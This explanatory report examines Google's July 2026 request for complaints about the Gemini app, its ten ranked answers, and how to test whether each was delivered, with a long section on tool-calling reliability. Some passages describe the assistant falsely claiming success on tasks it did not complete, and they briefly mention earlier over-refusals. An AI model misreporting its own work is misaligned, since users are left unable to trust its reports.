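# Google's July 2026 request for complaints about the Gemini app, and what it fixed

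## What Woodward asked, and the state of the Gemini app in July 2026

The Gemini app is Google's consumer AI assistant, available on the web, on phones and on computers. Its closest competitor is OpenAI's ChatGPT. On July 8, 2026, Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the app, asked users on the social network X what the app still did badly. The next day he published a ranked list of the ten most common requests, with Google's answer to each. Google committed to some change in most of its answers, in terms that ranged from "Doing this" to "we'll figure something out", and refused one request.

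Woodward asked what people were surprised Gemini still could not do well, and what Google "should have fixed a long time ago", according to Android Authority's *Google asked what Gemini still gets wrong, and users didn't hold back* (2026). More than 1,400 replies came in within 12 hours, according to 9to5Google's *Google asks for Gemini app feedback & details top 10 requests*. The total had passed 1,700 by the afternoon of July 9, when Android Authority ran its story. The News International's *Google admits biggest Gemini app problems, promises major fixes* (2026) reports that just over 300 came in overnight and that Woodward reported having read them all.

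Woodward called the resulting ranking a "Top 10 stack rank from your feedback so far". The post, as 9to5Google reproduced it, gives no tally for any item, so it doesn't show how far apart the complaints were. The sample was also small and self-selected. Two weeks later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) that the app had 950 million monthly users, so there were fewer than two replies for every million users. The people who replied were on X and cared enough to answer a Google executive, so they probably lean towards heavy and technical use. This doesn't make their complaints wrong, but the ranking can't be treated as a survey of Gemini's users.

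Woodward had the authority to make promises about the product. Woodward's X profile, as cited by Android Authority, listed Google Labs, the Gemini app and Google AI Studio. Google Labs is the company's unit for experimental AI products, and AI Studio is the site where developers try its models. Google's *Josh Woodward*, a short official biography, also credits Woodward with helping to found the company's Next Billion Users effort and to create Chromebooks, its line of laptops. Woodward took over the Gemini app from Sissie Hsiao in April 2025 and kept Google Labs as well. By July 2026, some of what Google "should have fixed a long time ago" had gone unfixed for the fifteen months Woodward had run the app.

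### The app, its models and its plans

Google uses the name Gemini for both its AI models and its chat app. The models take in text, images or sound and produce an answer. Google puts them into its search engine and sells other companies access to them. Google built the app around these models for the public. It includes a chat window, saved conversations, connections to Gmail and other services, and a menu for choosing a model. In June 2026 that menu included, from least to most capable, 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro.

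How soon Google can fix a problem depends partly on whether it lies in the app's code or in the model. Google's engineers can correct code that makes a chat jump about when the user scrolls, and send out an update within days. But if the assistant picks the wrong tool, or picks the right one and fills in the request badly, the fix may have to wait for a better model, and the head of the app does not fully control when new models are released.

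Google's latest figure for the app's audience, from October 28, 2026, is more than one billion monthly users. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, compares that with earlier quarterly figures of 650 million a year before, more than 750 million at the end of 2025, and 950 million in July. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports Pichai as saying only that the app had reached one billion users, while the company's earnings presentation specifies monthly active users. A monthly count treats a person who asks one question in four weeks the same as a person who works in the app all day. Pichai said in July that daily users had tripled in a year but gave no number, and the October documents, as Rijo points out, contain no figure for daily use or for paying subscribers. So nobody outside Google can say how many people use the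 app heavily enough to encounter the faults on Woodward's list.

The app is free to use, and Google sells three subscriptions on top of that.

| Plan | Monthly price | Source and date of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | |
| Google AI Plus | $7.99 | Zenken's *Gemini Usage Limits Explained* (2026), March 2026 |
| Google AI Pro | $20 | Android Central's *Google breaks down Gemini's daily limits for prompts and image creation* |
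| Google AI Ultra | from $100 | Google's *Release Notes* (2026), May 2026 |

A higher plan allows more use and sometimes includes features that cheaper plans lack. Until the spring of 2026, Google mostly stated the limits as a number of prompts a day. In May it switched to what it calls compute-based limits. According to T3's *Google's huge Gemini changes just kicked in*, how much of the allowance a prompt uses depends on its complexity, the features it uses and the length of the chat. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit. AI Pro's allowance is four times that of the free plan.

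These tiers make it harder to judge whether Google has delivered something, because it often releases a feature to Ultra subscribers in the United States months before anyone else. The models available on each tier also changed after July. According to Rijo, free accounts lost the Flash and Pro models on October 9 and kept only Flash-Lite, and four days later Google released its new Gemini 4 Argon model to consumers only on the Pro and Ultra plans. By December, a free user who had complained to Woodward in July about a wrong answer from Flash could no longer check on the same plan whether Flash had improved.

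Gemini Spark, which Google mentions in several of its answers, is an agent inside the app that works through multi-step jobs from the user, such as putting together a document from files on a computer, without further prompting. Google announced it on May 19, offered it first to Ultra subscribers in the United States, and on June 30 added it to the Mac app for Ultra subscribers in supported countries.

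### From the May redesign to the July post

Complaints about the app's design predated the July post. In December 2025, Android Authority's *6 design misses stopping Gemini from catching up to ChatGPT* argued that people tried each new Gemini model for a day or two and then went back to ChatGPT, partly because the Gemini app "simply isn't as inviting". Google was already redesigning the app by then.

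Google launched the redesign, which it calls Neural Expressive, on May 19, 2026, during I/O, its annual developer conference. Neural Expressive is a design language, a common set of rules for how an interface looks and behaves, and it was meant to move away from what Google called "a plain wall of text". For some topics, the app could now answer with images set among the paragraphs, timelines, pictures that users can explore layer by layer, or a narrated video of 30 to 60 seconds. The layered pictures and videos were available only in English and only with the Pro model.

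A good deal else came out on the same day:

- Gemini 3.5 Flash, a faster everyday model, for all users
- Gemini Omni, which makes and edits video from a conversation, for paying subscribers
- Daily Brief, a morning digest that draws on the user's Gmail and Calendar, for subscribers in the United States
- a version of Gemini Live, the spoken mode, that runs inside an ordinary chat
- connections to the restaurant-booking service OpenTable, the design tool Canva and the grocery service Instacart
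- the $100 Ultra plan, and Spark

Spark, Daily Brief and the new connections are useful only if the app can reliably read from other programs and, in some cases, act in them. Failing to find an email is a nuisance in a chatbot, but it can spoil the whole task when the user has left an agent to work alone, and the user may not notice until later. These launches made Gemini more dependent on its connections to other software, and seven weeks later the top two complaints on Woodward's list were both about those connections.

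According to Siegler, a technology commentator, Pichai said on stage at I/O in May that Google's flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would come the following month. On July 22 Pichai told investors that it was "currently in testing", so the Pro model in the app on the day of Woodward's post was still 3.1 Pro, which Google had released on February 19. The Decoder reported that Pichai acknowledged on the same earnings call that Google needed a more capable base model before it could catch up with its rivals. This was an awkward time to promise quick progress on any complaint that only a better model could fix.

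The app also had an outage on June 10. Simons (2026), in *Gemini not working for you?*, used reports on the outage-tracking site Downdetector to trace its start to just after 6:00 a.m. US Eastern time. Users saw error codes 1099 and 1076 instead of answers. Google's status pages showed no problem at first. By 11:50 the company had acknowledged the errors but had not yet found the cause. Woodward also posted about the problem. Jetstream's *Rare Occurrence* (2026), a blog post on the outage, states that about 90% of attempts to send a prompt failed, whichever model the user had chosen.

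Jetstream does not explain who measured the 90% figure, which may come from the blogger's own attempts. The figure also fits badly with Simons's finding that some of Android Authority's staff could use the app normally, while others had trouble only with particular models or with several questions in a row. The failure was serious for the people it hit, but the share of all prompts that failed across the service is unknown. Jetstream adds that such outages are rare for Gemini, so the episode, which came four weeks before Woodward's question, is better evidence of one bad day than of chronic unreliability.

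Despite all this, the app was gaining users quickly. Rijo reports that the measurement firm Comscore estimated Gemini's share of the prompts Americans typed into seven leading assistants rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Comscore did not publish its panel sizes or margins of error, but noise alone is unlikely to explain a shift that large. Many of Gemini's new users knew ChatGPT well and could compare the two.

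On July 9, the day Woodward published the list, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model and ChatGPT Work, a product for automating workplace tasks, and got most of the day's headlines. Ten days later, *5 things Gemini still can't do that keep me paying for ChatGPT* (2026), by another Android Authority writer who used both assistants daily, praised how quickly Google had caught up but still gave ChatGPT the lead in overall usability.

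### Earlier requests for feedback

Google had handled complaints about Gemini this way before, starting in the app's first week. In February 2024 the company renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini and released an Android app that could replace Google Assistant, the older voice helper on its phones. The new app could not set reminders, play music from other companies' services or start routines (stored sequences of actions, such as those for bedtime). On Friday, February 9, Jack Krawczyk, then the product lead for Gemini, posted a "day 2 recap" on X that listed what people liked and what Google had to fix. "Keep your feedback coming. We're reading it all," he wrote, as quoted in Android Central's *Google vows to address Gemini's existing issues fast*.

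9to5Google's *Lack of Assistant features, more on Google's list* describes the part of the post headed "things to fix ASAP". The "top priority" was refusals, the cases where Gemini declined to answer. Krawczyk also promised work on the missing Assistant tasks and on what the post called "preachy guardrails", and noted that users wanted Gemini to run code. The last item was that Android users still had to press a button to send a request after speaking it.

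Google fixed the voice input almost at once. A week after the first post, Krawczyk reported that Google had, by its own figure, cut refusals by roughly half, according to Android Central's *Google promised to fix Gemini, and some improvements are already here*, which added that some of the other problems persisted. The voice input problem was a small interface fault, and Google could reduce refusals without building anything new. The missing Assistant features had to wait because they needed new connections to other software.

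Krawczyk's 2024 list of things people liked included "Not hitting usage caps" and "Integration with tools (Gmail, Maps)". By the early summer of 2026 users were complaining loudly about usage caps, and in July the first of the ten requests concerned the unreliability of Gemini's links with Gmail and Google's other office apps. People had come to expect much more of those links by then. In February 2024 the connection covered only Gmail, Drive and Docs, and a user who asked it to find one email was asking for far less than Google now offers with Spark.

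Woodward had also asked for feedback before July 2026. 9to5Google and The News International both mention earlier rounds, but neither dates them or reports what came of them. There is better evidence that Google staff answered individual complaints on X. Gizbot reported that, before the redesign, Woodward's colleague Kilpatrick confirmed to a user there that Woodward's team was building a Gemini app for the Mac. The same article covered Google's promise to overhaul the Gemini app's design. Google kept both commitments, releasing the Mac app on April 15, 2026 and the new design on May 19.

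The most recent case came six weeks before the July question. After subscribers complained that they reached the new compute-based limits too quickly, Woodward wrote on May 29, "We've heard your feedback", and announced several changes. Thurrott reported that prompts to the Flash-Lite model would no longer count against a user's quota, and that Google would cap how much of the quota a single prompt to the Pro model could use. Woodward described those changes as already rolling out, but most of the July answers were about work that Google had not finished or, in some cases, had not yet designed, and hardly any included a date.

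## The ten requests and a test for each answer

Woodward's answers are at most a few sentences long. The table lists the ten requests in his order, with the main words of each answer as 9to5Google reproduced them.

| No. | Request | What it concerns | Google's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More reliable Google Workspace integrations | Gemini's links with Google's office and communication apps, such as Gmail, Docs and Calendar | "On it"; needs to be "much better across the entire app" |
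| 2 | More reliable tool calling | A model's structured requests to other programs, whose results it then uses | "Strongly agree"; expect "noticeable gains soon" |
| 3 | Projects and folders for chats | Sorting chats; the app already had notebooks, which group chats with source documents | Notebooks are "not enough"; "We'll rethink this UX and will report back" |
| 4 | MCPs and custom skills | Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data; and saved instructions for a particular kind of task | Early support exists in Spark; working to make it "more widely available" |
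| 5 | Deep Research improvements | A mode that searches many sources and writes a long report | Called both ideas good; "we'll figure something out" |
| 6 | Remove watermarks from Nano Banana | The visible mark on pictures from Google's image model | "We'll chat about this later today" |
| 7 | Edit any message in chat history | Correcting an earlier prompt in place | "On it"; will "aim to do this" and keep chat branching |
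| 8 | More accurate voice dictation | Turning speech into text inside the app | "We're prioritizing this area overall" |
| 9 | Fix mobile scrolling bugs | Faults when users scroll on phones | "Doing this" |
| 10 | Fix "Celebrity Likeness" guardrails | Limits on making images of famous people | "We plan to keep this as-is right now" |

The Deep Research request had two parts. Users wanted to export reports to NotebookLM, Google's tool for working from documents the user chooses, which the company renamed Gemini Notebook in July 2026. They also wanted to switch between Deep Research and the ordinary Flash and Pro models within one chat. Woodward admitted not having known about either problem.

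### How firmly Google committed itself

Google made its firmest commitments on scrolling bugs, Workspace and message editing, where Woodward described work as under way. His phrase about message editing, "aim to do this", is weaker than the unqualified "doing this" because it leaves room for failure.

Woodward gave no measure of improvement for tool calling or dictation. He said users could expect "noticeable gains" in tool calling. For dictation, he promised only to make the area a priority, look into the replies and perhaps message a few users for details.

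In its answer on chat folders, Google committed to a new design and a report on it, but not to releasing folders. On MCP and custom skills, Google had a working feature and promised to offer it to more people. Woodward promised to look for a solution for Deep Research and watermarks, though his only definite commitment on watermarks was to discuss them with colleagues that day. The tenth answer is a refusal, but the words "right now" leave room for Google to change its mind.

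No answer included a date for a fix, so Google didn't miss a stated deadline. "Later today" referred to a discussion, and "soon", for tool calling, could mean weeks or months. But by early December almost five months had passed, which is longer than "soon" suggests for an app that gets new features every few weeks.

A firm answer isn't always easy to check. "On it" is a firm response to the Workspace complaint, but it isn't obvious how reliable the links must be to count as fixed. "We'll figure something out" is much less firm, but anyone who has Deep Research can check in a minute whether a report exports to Gemini Notebook.

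### Woodward's words and the press accounts

9to5Google added its own comments in separate bullets beneath some of the answers. Under the answer about tool calling, it wrote that the improvements "sound like they come from underlying improvements to future models". That's plausible, but Woodward's answer doesn't mention models.

The next day The News International reported the guess as Google's plan, with improvements due "soon" thanks to "future model enhancements". It also named five partner companies (Canva, Dropbox, Instacart, OpenTable and Zillow) in its account of the MCP answer. Woodward had mentioned only "a few connected apps", and the five names appear in 9to5Google's commentary. The mistake about models could mislead someone checking Google's record, because Google could keep a promise of a better model by releasing one, even if Gemini still sent the wrong request to Calendar.

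Android Authority kept closer to the original. It noted that Woodward gave no precise timeline for tool calling, and it put the refusal on celebrity likenesses near the top of the story. It added its own remark that "deepfake creators may prefer to stick to other models." Woodward's list doesn't make clear whether users wanted looser limits or fewer mistaken refusals. Two weeks later, in an article about watermarks, Android Authority wrote that "thousands" of users had responded, although its count on July 9 was just over 1,700.

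The News International wrote in its headline that Google "promises major fixes". That is fair for Workspace, a serious problem that Google was already working on. It is arguable for tool calling, where Woodward promised gains of unknown size, and for chat folders, which Google promised to reconsider. Google gave firm answers on scrolling and message editing, but these are smaller fixes. The headline is too strong for the other five requests, and the article left out two of the least encouraging answers, on watermarks and celebrity likenesses.

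### What would count as done

A test based only on Woodward's wording would sometimes be too easy to pass, as with the answer on MCP and custom skills. According to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), users could connect their own apps to Spark through MCP from June 29. But on July 9, only Ultra subscribers had Spark, and Google did not yet offer it in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, India, Japan and several other places. On July 14 Google began opening it to Ultra subscribers in Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, India, Japan and South Korea, and on July 16 it began adding Pro subscribers in the United States.

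Within a week of the list, Google had made the feature "more widely available". But free users still had no access, as Engadget's *Google is expanding access to its Gemini Spark agentic AI assistant* pointed out, and neither did anyone in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK or Nigeria. Google had done what it literally promised, but most of the app's users saw no difference.

The tests below therefore measure whether users got what they asked for. Where Woodward specified who should benefit, the test uses that description. For example, improving Spark alone doesn't fulfill the Workspace request, because Woodward wrote that the links had to improve "across the entire app". For the other requests, a fix should reach everyone who already has the faulty feature, and the request is partly done if the fix reaches only some of them.

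| Request | Done when | Who must have it | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Workspace | Everyday jobs, such as finding an email or adding an event, succeed clearly more often in ordinary chats as well as in Spark | Everyone who can connect Workspace, on the web and phones | Repeated trials, before and after |
| 2. Tool calling | Gemini picks the right tool and fills in the request correctly more often than in July | Users of every plan, with the models that plan includes | Repeated trials, supported by test scores |
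| 3. Folders | A user can put any chat in a named folder or project and find it there | All signed-in users, on the web and phones | Google's help page on managing chats |
| 4. MCP and skills | Users can add their own connections and skills, and Google offers more ready-made connections | Free users and subscribers, country by country | Google's Spark updates and help pages |
| 5. Deep Research | Reports export to Gemini Notebook, and users can change modes within a chat | Everyone who can run Deep Research | Help pages, confirmed by use |
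| 6. Watermarks | A user can save an image without the visible mark | Every plan, in each country whose rules allow it | A release note or help page that names plans and countries |
| 7. Message editing | A user can change any earlier message, and branching still works | All signed-in users, on the web, Android and iPhone | Help page, confirmed by use |
| 8. Dictation | The app makes clearly fewer mistakes with the same recorded speech | Everyone who dictates in the app, in each supported language | Comparison of old and new transcripts |
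| 9. Scrolling | The faults users reported no longer occur | All users of the Android and iPhone apps | Reports from users on both systems |
| 10. Celebrity likeness | Google promised no change, so the check is whether the limits stayed the same | All users who can make images | Google's policies and repeated prompts |

Reliability is the hardest thing here to measure. Suppose a job for Spark takes five steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time, and a failure at any step ruins the result. If the failures are independent, the whole job succeeds about 77% of the time. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, the job would succeed about 95% of the time. A modest gain in tool calling can therefore make a large difference on long tasks but very little difference when someone asks Gemini to find one email.

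Small improvements are also difficult to detect from outside Google. A reporter who tries ten requests will notice if half of them fail, but ten attempts can't distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 95%. Detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) would take more than 400 attempts before the change and as many after it. Woodward published no success rate for July, so Google's critics and defenders have no starting figure to compare later results with.

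### Which evidence to trust

Google's release notes and help pages are usually the best evidence of whether a feature exists. They can also settle who has it. The release note for Spark on the Mac, for example, specifies the language, plan, minimum age and device. Sometimes the details are too vague. *Meet Tasks in Gemini*, Google's page on the app's feature for multi-step jobs, names six countries where adults can use the feature free of charge, but Google offers it to Pro and Ultra subscribers only in "select countries".

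The result of a test can also depend on the device. In November, Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini gains an in-chat editor for PDFs, Docs and Sheets* that phone users could edit only PDFs with the new editor, while slide decks and code files required the web version. Testing it only on a laptop would have missed these limits.

A March 2026 copy of Google's help page *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* covers pinning, renaming and deleting chats but doesn't mention folders. If Google has since added instructions for moving a chat into a folder, that would be good evidence that it has met the third request.

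Google's pages are much weaker evidence of quality. Google used the phrase "tackle your everyday tasks with greater confidence" when it released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, and again for Gemini 3.6 Flash on July 21, twelve days after Woodward's list. Neither entry mentions more reliable tool calling. The release notes mostly cover new models and features, so Google could fix a scrolling bug without adding an entry.

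Hands-on reports from journalists or users who have tried the feature come next. They can show that it works on a particular account and device, which an announcement cannot. For instance, Woodward announced chat branching in late April 2026, but according to Jetstream (2026) only some users had it at first. Sometimes the delay is short. 9to5Google reported on July 1 that Spark was getting links to Dropbox and Zillow, and Google says that rollout began on July 7.

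For Workspace, tool calling and dictation, users asked for existing features to work better, so good hands-on tests are better evidence than a release note. They are also better evidence than a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks for scoring models. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) reported on October 1 that Google's new flagship model had impressive scores, but that some people claimed it did poorly in real use. Google disputed the criticism. Neither the scores nor the complaints show whether Gemini had got better at, say, adding events to a calendar.

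An app teardown, in which someone inspects an app's code for unreleased features, ranks last. It can show that Google is working on a feature, but the company may change it or never release it. In *Gemini could soon make it easy to find chats where you left*, Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026) found signs of a filter for chats that contain an unsent draft, and warned that the code was a work in progress. Android Authority's July article on watermarks was also based on a teardown. It was therefore evidence that Google had started on the sixth request, but it didn't show that any user could remove the mark yet.

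### Message editing as an example

Suppose a user plans a trip with Gemini over ten messages and then notices that the second message gave the wrong month. The user wants to correct that message and have Gemini answer it again, without re-explaining the whole trip.

The app already had an editing button. According to Google's help page *Use Gemini Apps*, a user clicks "Edit text" beside a prompt, changes it and clicks "Update", and Gemini writes a new response. Google doesn't specify there which prompts users can edit. It limits regeneration, which produces a new answer to an unchanged prompt, to the latest response in a chat, according to *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*. Workalizer, a software vendor's blog, cites a thread in Google's support forum as evidence that users could edit only their most recent prompt. A vendor's blog is a weak source, but this limit would explain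 why people asked Woodward to let them edit "any" message.

Users could partly work around this by branching. As Android Authority described it, a user opens the menu on one of Gemini's earlier responses and chooses "Branch in new chat". The new chat contains everything up to and including that response. The traveller could branch from Gemini's first response and retype the second message with the right month, but would then have two chats to keep track of.

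To test Google's answer, a user should open a chat with several exchanges, edit an early prompt and check that Gemini responds to the corrected version. The user can then ask a follow-up question to see whether Gemini still relies on the old wording. Next, the user should branch from an earlier response and check that the history in the new chat ends at that response. The user should repeat these tests on the web, Android and iPhone, with both free and paid accounts.

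The request is done if editing and branching work in all these places, and partly done if users can edit old messages only on the web or only with a subscription. Code found in a teardown would show only that Google had started work on it. The file editor that Rijo described doesn't count, because it changes documents, not messages.

Artificial Ideas' *What the Edit Button Actually Does in ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) found that editing a prompt in Gemini permanently deleted the original and its response, while ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude kept both versions. The guide was drafted by AI, and its publisher reports checking it against the live apps on May 5. Woodward promised to keep branching but didn't mention saving the original, so Google could pass the test even if users still can't undo an edit.

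## Making Gemini work reliably with Gmail, Docs and other tools

The first two of the ten requests overlap. Gemini reads a user's email or edits a spreadsheet by calling tools, so poor tool calling makes its connections to Google Workspace unreliable. Those connections can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as an expired permission or a fault in Gmail, and in either case the user sees an unfinished task.

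### One request, step by step

A user might type, "Find the plumber's invoice in my email and put the total in my budget spreadsheet." The model can't open Gmail or Google Sheets by itself. It can only produce a request for the app's ordinary code to carry out. Along with the user's message, the app sends the model a list of tools. Each entry gives the tool's name, a short description and the details the tool needs, called arguments. An email search tool might need search words and a range of dates.

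The details vary between systems, but the job runs roughly like this:

1. The model chooses a tool, in this case email search.
2. It fills in the arguments, perhaps "plumber invoice" and the last 60 days.
3. The app checks that the user has given it permission to read Gmail. For some actions, it also asks the user to approve that particular step.
4. Gmail runs the search and returns, say, three messages. The model plays no part in this.
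5. The app passes the messages to the model, which has to work out which one contains the invoice.
6. The model requests the next tool, to open the attachment, and the cycle starts again.

The job takes about six calls: search the email, open the attachment, find the spreadsheet, read its column headings, write the total, and read the cell back to check it. Each call can fail in a different way.

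| Stage | Typical failure | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tool | The model searches the web when it should search Gmail, or calls no tool at all | General advice on finding invoices, or a claim that Gemini can't read email |
| Filling in the arguments | The model gives the wrong sender or too short a range of dates | "No invoice found", or last year's invoice |
| Permission | The user never connected Gmail, or doesn't notice a request for approval | A prompt to connect the app, or a task that never finishes |
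| Execution | Gmail or Sheets responds slowly or returns an error | An error message, a long wait, or the same row twice |
| Reading the result | The model mistakes the subtotal for the total | A plausible but wrong number in the right cell |
| The next call | The model stops once it has found the invoice, or writes to a new file | The total in the chat, and nothing in the budget |
| The final reply | The model reports success although nothing reached the spreadsheet | "Done", and an empty cell |

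Some of these faults are much easier to catch than others. If the model writes a date in a format that Gmail doesn't accept, Gmail returns an error and the model can try again. But if the format is valid and the date is wrong, the search runs normally and finds nothing, so neither the app nor the model has any sign of a problem.

The duplicate row appears when Sheets adds the row but its confirmation never reaches the app, so the app treats the attempt as failed and repeats it.

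Google launched Gemini Agent, an experimental tool for multi-step tasks, in November 2025 and designed it to ask the user before any critical action, such as sending an email. Asking first protects the user from some mistakes, but a task can stall while the user is away. On July 13, 2026, according to Google's list of Spark updates, the company added more detail to the notifications that Spark sends when it needs the user's input.

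A false claim of success is worse than an ordinary failure because the user has no reason to check. The model generates its closing message the same way as the rest of its answer, so unless the app compares that message with what happened, the model can produce "I've added the total" when the spreadsheet edit failed or the model never requested it. Developers can reduce the risk by making the app read the cell back before it reports success, or by showing the user a link to the changed row.

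Varun Mohan, who leads Google's coding tool Antigravity, made a similar point about programming in a November 30 interview, saying that an agent is "only as reliable as the feedback loops you give it". The interview appears in Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of Google's announcements. A programming agent can run tests to find out whether its code works, but there are no such tests for a household budget, so the app has to supply the check.

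### How small errors add up

If failures are independent and each call succeeds with probability *p*, a job of *n* calls succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ, which gives the 77% success rate for a five-step Spark job.

| Calls in the job | Success if each call works 95% of the time | Success if each call works 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |

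The six-call invoice job would succeed about 74% of the time at the lower rate and 94% at the higher one. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of Gemini's reliability.

Compounding errors may help explain why users complained so much about reliability just as Google was releasing better models. For example, an older assistant might have handled one-call requests correctly 90% of the time. If a newer one gets each call right 97% of the time but people now give it ten-call jobs, it completes only about 74% of them, so users see more failures even though each call is more reliable.

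Real failures aren't independent, though, so the actual success rate can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. Many failures share a cause. Suppose the connection to Gmail is broken for 5% of jobs, so that every call in those jobs fails, and every call in the other jobs works. Then 95% of calls succeed, and so do 95% of jobs, however long they are. The formula would predict far too many failed jobs in this case.

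Long jobs can also get harder as they go on. The model has to keep track of more messages, files and earlier decisions, so the tenth tool call may be less reliable than the first. If so, a success rate measured on short requests would overstate how reliable the model is on long jobs.

Retrying a failed call also helps. If each attempt independently fails 5% of the time, both attempts fail only 0.25% of the time, and a ten-call job succeeds about 98% of the time. But a retry helps only when the app or the model can detect the failure and the cause has gone away, so it won't fix a subtotal in the wrong cell or an expired permission.

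### What users said was failing

Woodward called Workspace reliability the "clear #1 request" but gave no examples. Some appear in *The 2026 Stability Crisis* (2026), a thread on Google's forum for AI developers that began after the I/O conference in May. Around June, one user wrote that they had asked Gemini for a fairly simple setup in Google Sheets, and that it worked for five minutes and produced a file with a single line of text in the first cell.

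The same user complained that Gemini sometimes "imagines that it did a task", and that it would promise to fix a mistake and then stop. Others in the thread described answers that hung on "Thinking…" and a chat that kept repeating an old reply whatever they typed. In another user's long chat, Gemini began to deny having produced earlier work. That user got the chat working again by solving the immediate problem in a new chat and pasting the result into the old one, which suggests that the conversation's length was part of the problem.

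The spreadsheet failure looks like a job that stopped after its first successful write, but an outsider can't be sure. A thread with "crisis" in its title doesn't attract many satisfied users, so you can't tell from it how common these faults were. One participant claimed that the false reports of success were a documented bug named "False Completion State" and that Google was secretly moving people to the weaker Flash-Lite model, but the posts offer no evidence for either claim. The first-hand descriptions are more useful because they match failures that are likely given how tool calling is designed.

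Some of the apparent unreliability came from missing features. Spark could not connect to Google Keep (notes) or Google Tasks (to-do lists) until June 29, ten days before Woodward published his list. If someone asked Spark to add a to-do item in early June, the request would have failed, and better tool calling could not have fixed it.

There was also little public data to compare with these complaints. In the first half of 2026, the technology site Gadget Hacks reported that no published benchmark covered Gemini's performance in Docs, Slides, Drive or Meet. It advised readers to use Gemini's Workspace features for first drafts and summaries, and to review anything before sending it. That advice is sensible for a document the user will read anyway, but harder to follow when an agent is working through a mailbox while the user does something else.

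### What Google added to Workspace after July

Google's first relevant update came on July 14, five days after the list. Spark could now edit private spreadsheets and presentations, read comments on them, and edit shared files. It could also add images to documents and presentations, and refine documents in Canvas, the app's editing panel. Google had very likely been working on these features before Woodward asked his question, since five days is too short to build and test them.

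All of these were new abilities. They could prevent some failures, such as when a user asked Spark to deal with comments it previously couldn't read. They also made mistakes more harmful, because a wrong edit to a shared budget affects everyone who relies on it.

Google also claimed that Spark had become more than 50% faster (Gangwar, 2026, *Gemini Spark can now do more things for you and is faster*). From July 13 Spark could retrieve several sources at once, which may account for some of the gain. Greater speed makes an agent more pleasant to use, but it doesn't make the agent less likely to pick the wrong invoice. These changes applied only to Spark, not to the whole app.

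Google next added voice features to the Gmail, Docs and Keep apps in the first week of September (Li, 2026, *Google rolling out Gmail Live, Docs Live, and Keep Live*). It had announced them at I/O in May, so they weren't a response to the July complaints. Voice can also introduce another error, since the software may mishear a name or an amount before it chooses a tool.

On September 9 Google began letting users start work in one Workspace app from another. Google's *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026) gives the example of using the Gemini panel beside a Gmail message to create a tracker in a new spreadsheet. Previously, the user had to open Sheets first. Users could also send an email from Docs or schedule a meeting from Chat, Google's workplace messaging app.

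Before Gemini sends an email or schedules a meeting this way, it shows a preview card that the user can edit and must confirm. This lets the user catch mistakes, such as a wrong recipient or time, before anything happens. The card covers only messages and calendar commitments, so it doesn't help if Gemini puts a wrong figure in a document.

The September features were available only in English at first. Google offered them on two consumer plans, AI Pro and AI Ultra, but Pro subscribers didn't get scheduling. The features are in the panels inside Gmail, Docs and the other apps, so the same request may not work any better in the Gemini app.

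*Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app* (Li, 2026) reported on October 12 that Google was combining the Spark agent with the main chat. *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier* (Kerns, 2026) described the result on phones, where a "Task" button on the home screen replaced a Spark entry in a side menu and tasks were listed among the user's chats.

That made the agent easier to find, but the app still separated chatting from assigning a task. In November, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026) instructed users to switch a control from Chat to Tasks before typing a request. Someone who stayed in Chat and asked for an email might not benefit from Google's work on the agent.

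The largest change in access came on November 17, when Google made Tasks (formerly Spark) free in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India. In *Put Gemini to work for you*, Woodward (2026) also announced "deeper Google Workspace integration". Google said hundreds of millions of people would get the free version, according to the announcement as quoted in a Japanese news report, らぼまる's *Google、Gemini 4 Hydrogenを無料展開 複雑タスク対応* (2026).

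Steele retells an example Woodward gave from his own life. When the engine warning light came on in his minivan, Woodward asked Gemini to arrange a service. It called two nearby dealerships and found an appointment that fitted his Google Calendar. This shows that the system can complete a fairly long series of steps correctly. But it's one success, chosen by the executive in charge of the product, and readers can't know how many attempts went less well.

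The same update let Gemini make purchases within a budget, but it must get the user's approval before sharing payment details or private account information. These limits reduce the harm when Gemini makes a mistake, but they don't make mistakes less frequent.

Google had partly met the test for the first request by early December. It had enabled Gemini to do many more things in Workspace and had opened the agent to free users in six countries. Neither the July list of Spark updates nor the September announcement includes a success rate for everyday jobs. The evidence for greater reliability in ordinary chats is therefore much weaker than the evidence for new features.

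### Newer models and their scores

Woodward promised "noticeable gains soon" in tool calling. Those gains could come from better models as well as from Workspace features, and Google released several better models between July and December.

| Model | When it was in the app | Who could use it there |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | From July 21 | All users |
| Gemini 4 Argon | From October 13 | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers |
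| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | By early December | Everyone |
| Gemini 4 Neon | By November 24 | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | By early December | AI Ultra subscribers |
| Gemini 4 Live | By December 2 | Everyone, in the spoken mode |

Li (2026), in *Gemini app rolling out Gemini 4 Argon*, reported that the first Gemini 4 model reached the app three months after Woodward's promise, and only for subscribers. Google made smaller releases in between, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Tom's Guide covered in August in *Gemini 3.7 Flash is here*. Gemini 3.6 Flash came out early enough to fit Woodward's "soon", but Google's release note for it includes no figure for tool calling.

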